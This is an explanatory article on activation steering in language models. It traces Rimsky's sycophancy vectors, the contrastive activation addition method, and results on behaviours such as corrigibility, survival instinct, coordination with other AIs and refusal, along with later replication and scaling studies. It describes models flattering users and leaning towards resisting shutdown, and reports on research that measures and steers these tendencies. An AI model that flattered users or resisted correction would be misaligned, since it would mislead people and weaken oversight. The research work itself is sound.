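The new target was sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. For *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, posted in late July 2023, Rimsky used questions from the AI company Anthropic. In one, a PhD student complains that private firms have too much influence over language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The text is sycophantic if it ends with "(A)", for "Agree", but not if it ends with "(B)". Two texts that differ only in this final answer form a contrast pair.

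Rimsky ran Llama-2-7B on 5,000 pairs, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, and averaged the differences. She tried layers 28, 29 and 30 of the model's 32.

Most of the pairs concern opinions, but Rimsky tested the vector on TruthfulQA, whose questions have correct answers. Rimsky reasoned that a language model might store one picture of the world, along with how people's beliefs differ from it. Pushing such a model towards what people believe should also make it repeat common misconceptions. There would be no reason to expect this if the model stored many separate pictures of the world.

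Adding the vector worsened the TruthfulQA results, and subtracting it improved them. The model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you when the vector was added at layer 29, but that you would be fine when it was subtracted. The effect was weaker on questions GPT-4 had written to provoke sycophancy, which is unexpected for a sycophancy vector. Three of the nine published TruthfulQA answers with the vector added begin "The answer is, of course", so the vector may partly encode a confident tone.

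In August, Rimsky moved to Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained further with human feedback to act as an assistant. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* reports effects at layer 15 and at several layers from 21 to 28, but little effect at the other layers between 10 and 20. Claude 2 and GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions against reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores fell as the multiplier rose. The model said that a tortoise is generally faster than a hare when the vector was added at layer 24, and said the opposite when it was subtracted.

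At layers before 26, multipliers above 50 tended to cause grammatical errors and repeated words. Subtracting the vector also made the model disagree so much that it got some facts wrong. In Rimsky's example, the steered model denied that all positive numbers are positive, though the unsteered model got this wrong too.

A commenter asked where the post showed that subtraction improved the chat model, since most of the results had no unsteered baseline. Rimsky then ran a new test with that baseline at layers 13 to 30. Subtracting the vector, which is how someone would try to make a model more honest, had much less effect than adding it, and neither had any effect at layers 28 to 30.

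### How contrastive activation addition works

In December 2023, Rimsky and colleagues released the general method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). One of its target behaviours is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. A typical question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A is "Yes, I consent to this change", and answer B refuses. The method has four steps:

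1. Write each question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, and average the differences over all the pairs.
4. While the model writes a reply, add the average, times a multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt.

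As a formula, with *N* pairs and *a* for the recorded activations:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(question, matching answer) − *a*(question, opposite answer)]

A toy example shows why averaging helps. Suppose that, for one number in the residual stream, showing the behaviour adds 2 and ending in "A" instead of "B" adds 6. When the answer matching the behaviour is A, the difference is 2 + 6 = 8. When it is B, the difference is 2 − 6 = −4. Either pair alone gives a badly wrong estimate, but their average is 2, the effect of the behaviour alone.

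Averaging can't remove anything that all the matching answers share. The corrigible answer to the slang question is also the "yes" answer, so if most of the questions are like this, the vector could partly encode agreement.

| | Llama-7B post | Sycophancy posts | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | One mixing prompt | Contrast pairs (5,000 for the base model) | 290 to 1,000 contrast pairs per behaviour |
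| Site of the addition | Value vectors | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Main layers in the 7B model | 20 and 25 | 28 to 30 (base); 15 and 21 to 28 (chat) | 13 (chat) |

In all three cases, Rimsky took vectors from ordinary forward passes and added a multiple of them at one layer, without training anything. She did not explain why she stopped using the value vectors. Rimsky and colleagues later listed steering outside the residual stream as future work.

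The best layer was also much earlier, at about 13 in the 7B chat model and 14 or 15 in the 13B one. This may be partly because the team compared all layers at multipliers of −1 and 1, although the residual stream grows with depth and Rimsky had already found that later layers needed larger multipliers. The team acknowledges that this could have skewed the result.

### Who originated what

Alex Turner (2024), in *Steering Llama-2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, credits Rimsky with the original steering code, most of the experiments, and the idea of making steering vectors from a dataset of contrast pairs. Turner takes credit for the original idea of activation addition. Evan Hubinger, who supervised Rimsky, contributed direction and ideas for the first experiments.

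Neither this statement nor the CAA paper mentions the Llama-7B experiments. The paper doesn't cite the two sycophancy posts either, though it cites two other posts that Rimsky wrote that August. Given the timing and the shared author, the Llama-7B work probably contributed to CAA, but how much is unclear. Li and colleagues had also already averaged over many examples in their truthfulness experiment, as Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge.

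### Results on seven behaviours

Rimsky and colleagues tested each vector on 50 multiple-choice questions that they had not used to build it. The score is the average probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour. These are the results for Llama-2-13B-chat, steered at layer 13 with no special instructions:

| Behaviour | Subtracted (−1) | Unsteered | Added (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
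| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The label "survival instinct" is misleading because the team made accepting shutdown the positive end of the scale in its prompts and scoring instructions.

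Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions. The exception was sycophancy, the behaviour Rimsky had started with. Adding its vector lowered the score slightly in the 13B model and from 0.69 to 0.62 in the 7B model.

The results differed when the 7B model wrote free-form answers and GPT-4 rated them from 0 to 10. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 0.26 with the vector subtracted to 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added, though all three are very low. Refusal scores hardly changed (4.60, 4.62 and 4.62), although the refusal vector had worked well on multiple-choice questions. So a vector's success on one kind of test does not reliably predict its success on the other.

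The team measured steering's effect on general knowledge with 570 MMLU questions, each reduced to two possible answers. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Steering changed this to between 0.57 and 0.65, which the team describes as no significant effect. But random guessing would average 0.5, so a drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector caused that drop, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average to 0.58, though these are two of the changes a developer would most want to make.

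Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the TruthfulQA score slightly, by 0.02 in the 13B model and 0.01 in the 7B model.

### Would finetuning do as well?

Turner commented on the August post that Rimsky seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's finetuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that one could learn much about steering from this result. Greenblatt guessed that Meta had never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would eliminate it. Turner expected steering to add something even then.

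The CAA team tested this by using the same contrast pairs to make a vector and to finetune layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Claude 2 then judged free-form answers. Turner gives these shares of sycophantic answers:

| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not finetuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Finetuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

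The vector increased sycophancy more than finetuning did (22 against 12.5 per cent), and combining them increased it further. But Greenblatt's claim was about reducing sycophancy, and both methods brought it close to zero, so the experiment couldn't show whether combining them would reduce it further. Greenblatt also objected that it is unnatural to finetune a model on answer letters and then test it on free-form text. The results support Turner's view that the two methods' effects can add up, but they don't show that steering is better at reducing sycophancy.

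Across all seven behaviours the paper tested, steering compares less well with finetuning than the sycophancy result suggests. On free-form answers, finetuning the 7B model towards a behaviour gave a higher score than adding the vector at a multiplier of 1 for five of the seven, while the vector scored higher on sycophancy and myopic reward. The sycophancy result is hard to interpret because the finetuning had apparently failed. The model finetuned towards sycophancy chose the sycophantic answer on only 44 per cent of the test questions, whereas Turner's post reports over 95 per cent for its own finetuned models. Rimsky and colleagues didn't tune the finetuning settings, and say that a better baseline might shrink the advantage of adding CAA on top of finetuning. CAA has a clearer advantage in compute, since making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor and finetuning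 took about ten minutes on two.

### Later tests of reliability

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual questions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict which vectors will work. They applied CAA to six models and 38 datasets and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each vector, which is its squared length divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. The ratio is high when the positive and negative examples form tight, well-separated groups. It correlated strongly with how far steering moved the model's answers (*r* = 0.76). Users can therefore calculate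 it as a quick check before steering, although the correlation doesn't show that better separation causes better steering.

The closest thing to a replication is *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which covers the same seven behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat and three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each layer and multiplier on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new ones. CAA raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from the same pairs with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The best layers in Llama-2-7B-chat were 11 to 13, close to the original finding, while those in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were 17 to 19 of its 28 layers.

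Raj also set limits on how much accuracy a model could lose on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of 55 settings both steered the model and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of one point, only 9 of 24 did. The settings chosen under the three-point limit still lowered accuracy on a separate set of maths problems by about 10 points on average, although most of the individual drops were too uncertain to count as real.

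On free-form answers, the sycophancy vector again worked in both directions. The average sycophancy score, from 0 to 4, was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 with it added. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. The hallucination vector raised hallucination slightly whether Raj added or subtracted it. The refusal and sycophancy results resemble those of Rimsky and colleagues, which suggests that the gap between multiple-choice and free-form tests is real.

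### Vectors from general roles

Contrast pairs about sycophancy may not even be necessary. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a CAA sycophancy vector with "persona vectors" for general roles such as a skeptic or a judge. Other researchers had made the persona vectors without any sycophancy data, by comparing a model's activations when it plays a role with its activations when it acts as its default assistant character.

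The test used 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion. On average, three critical roles achieved 68 per cent of CAA's reduction in sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and 98 per cent in Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors also made Qwen noticeably less sycophantic, so its result is less impressive than the percentage suggests. Kelkar and colleagues still needed sycophancy questions to choose the multipliers, and they didn't test persona vectors designed for sycophancy.

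### Prompting and larger models

Anyone who can steer a model can usually prompt it instead. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluently it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

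Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and the best finetuning method scored 0.741. A steering vector made by subtracting the average activations of one set of texts from those of another scored only 0.239. This method is close to CAA, but the texts were not matched A/B pairs. Many of the concepts were also narrower than a trait like corrigibility. Still, these differences probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

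Steering may also get weaker as models grow. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each:

*y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*)

If *x* is the number of parameters in billions, the curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. Almost all of the decline happens between the 7B and 13B models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so this fit is weak evidence about other sizes. The study also covers only refusal.

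In the post on CAA, Turner hoped and expected that activation addition would work as well on frontier models and planned to try it on large models at Google DeepMind. Turner later added the note "I was wrong!" to this passage. The note gives no reason, but the results at DeepMind probably explain it. CAA did well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5. Turner and Mark Kurzeja therefore switched to BiDPO, a method that trains a steering vector step by step instead of averaging activations.

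On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the trained vector raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting 256 example questions in the prompt raised it by 4. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, which learned much better from examples, prompting reached 95 per cent and finetuning did at least as well, while the vector reached 92.6 per cent. The team then ended the project. Turner and Kurzeja call the result "largely negative", though they came to doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all.
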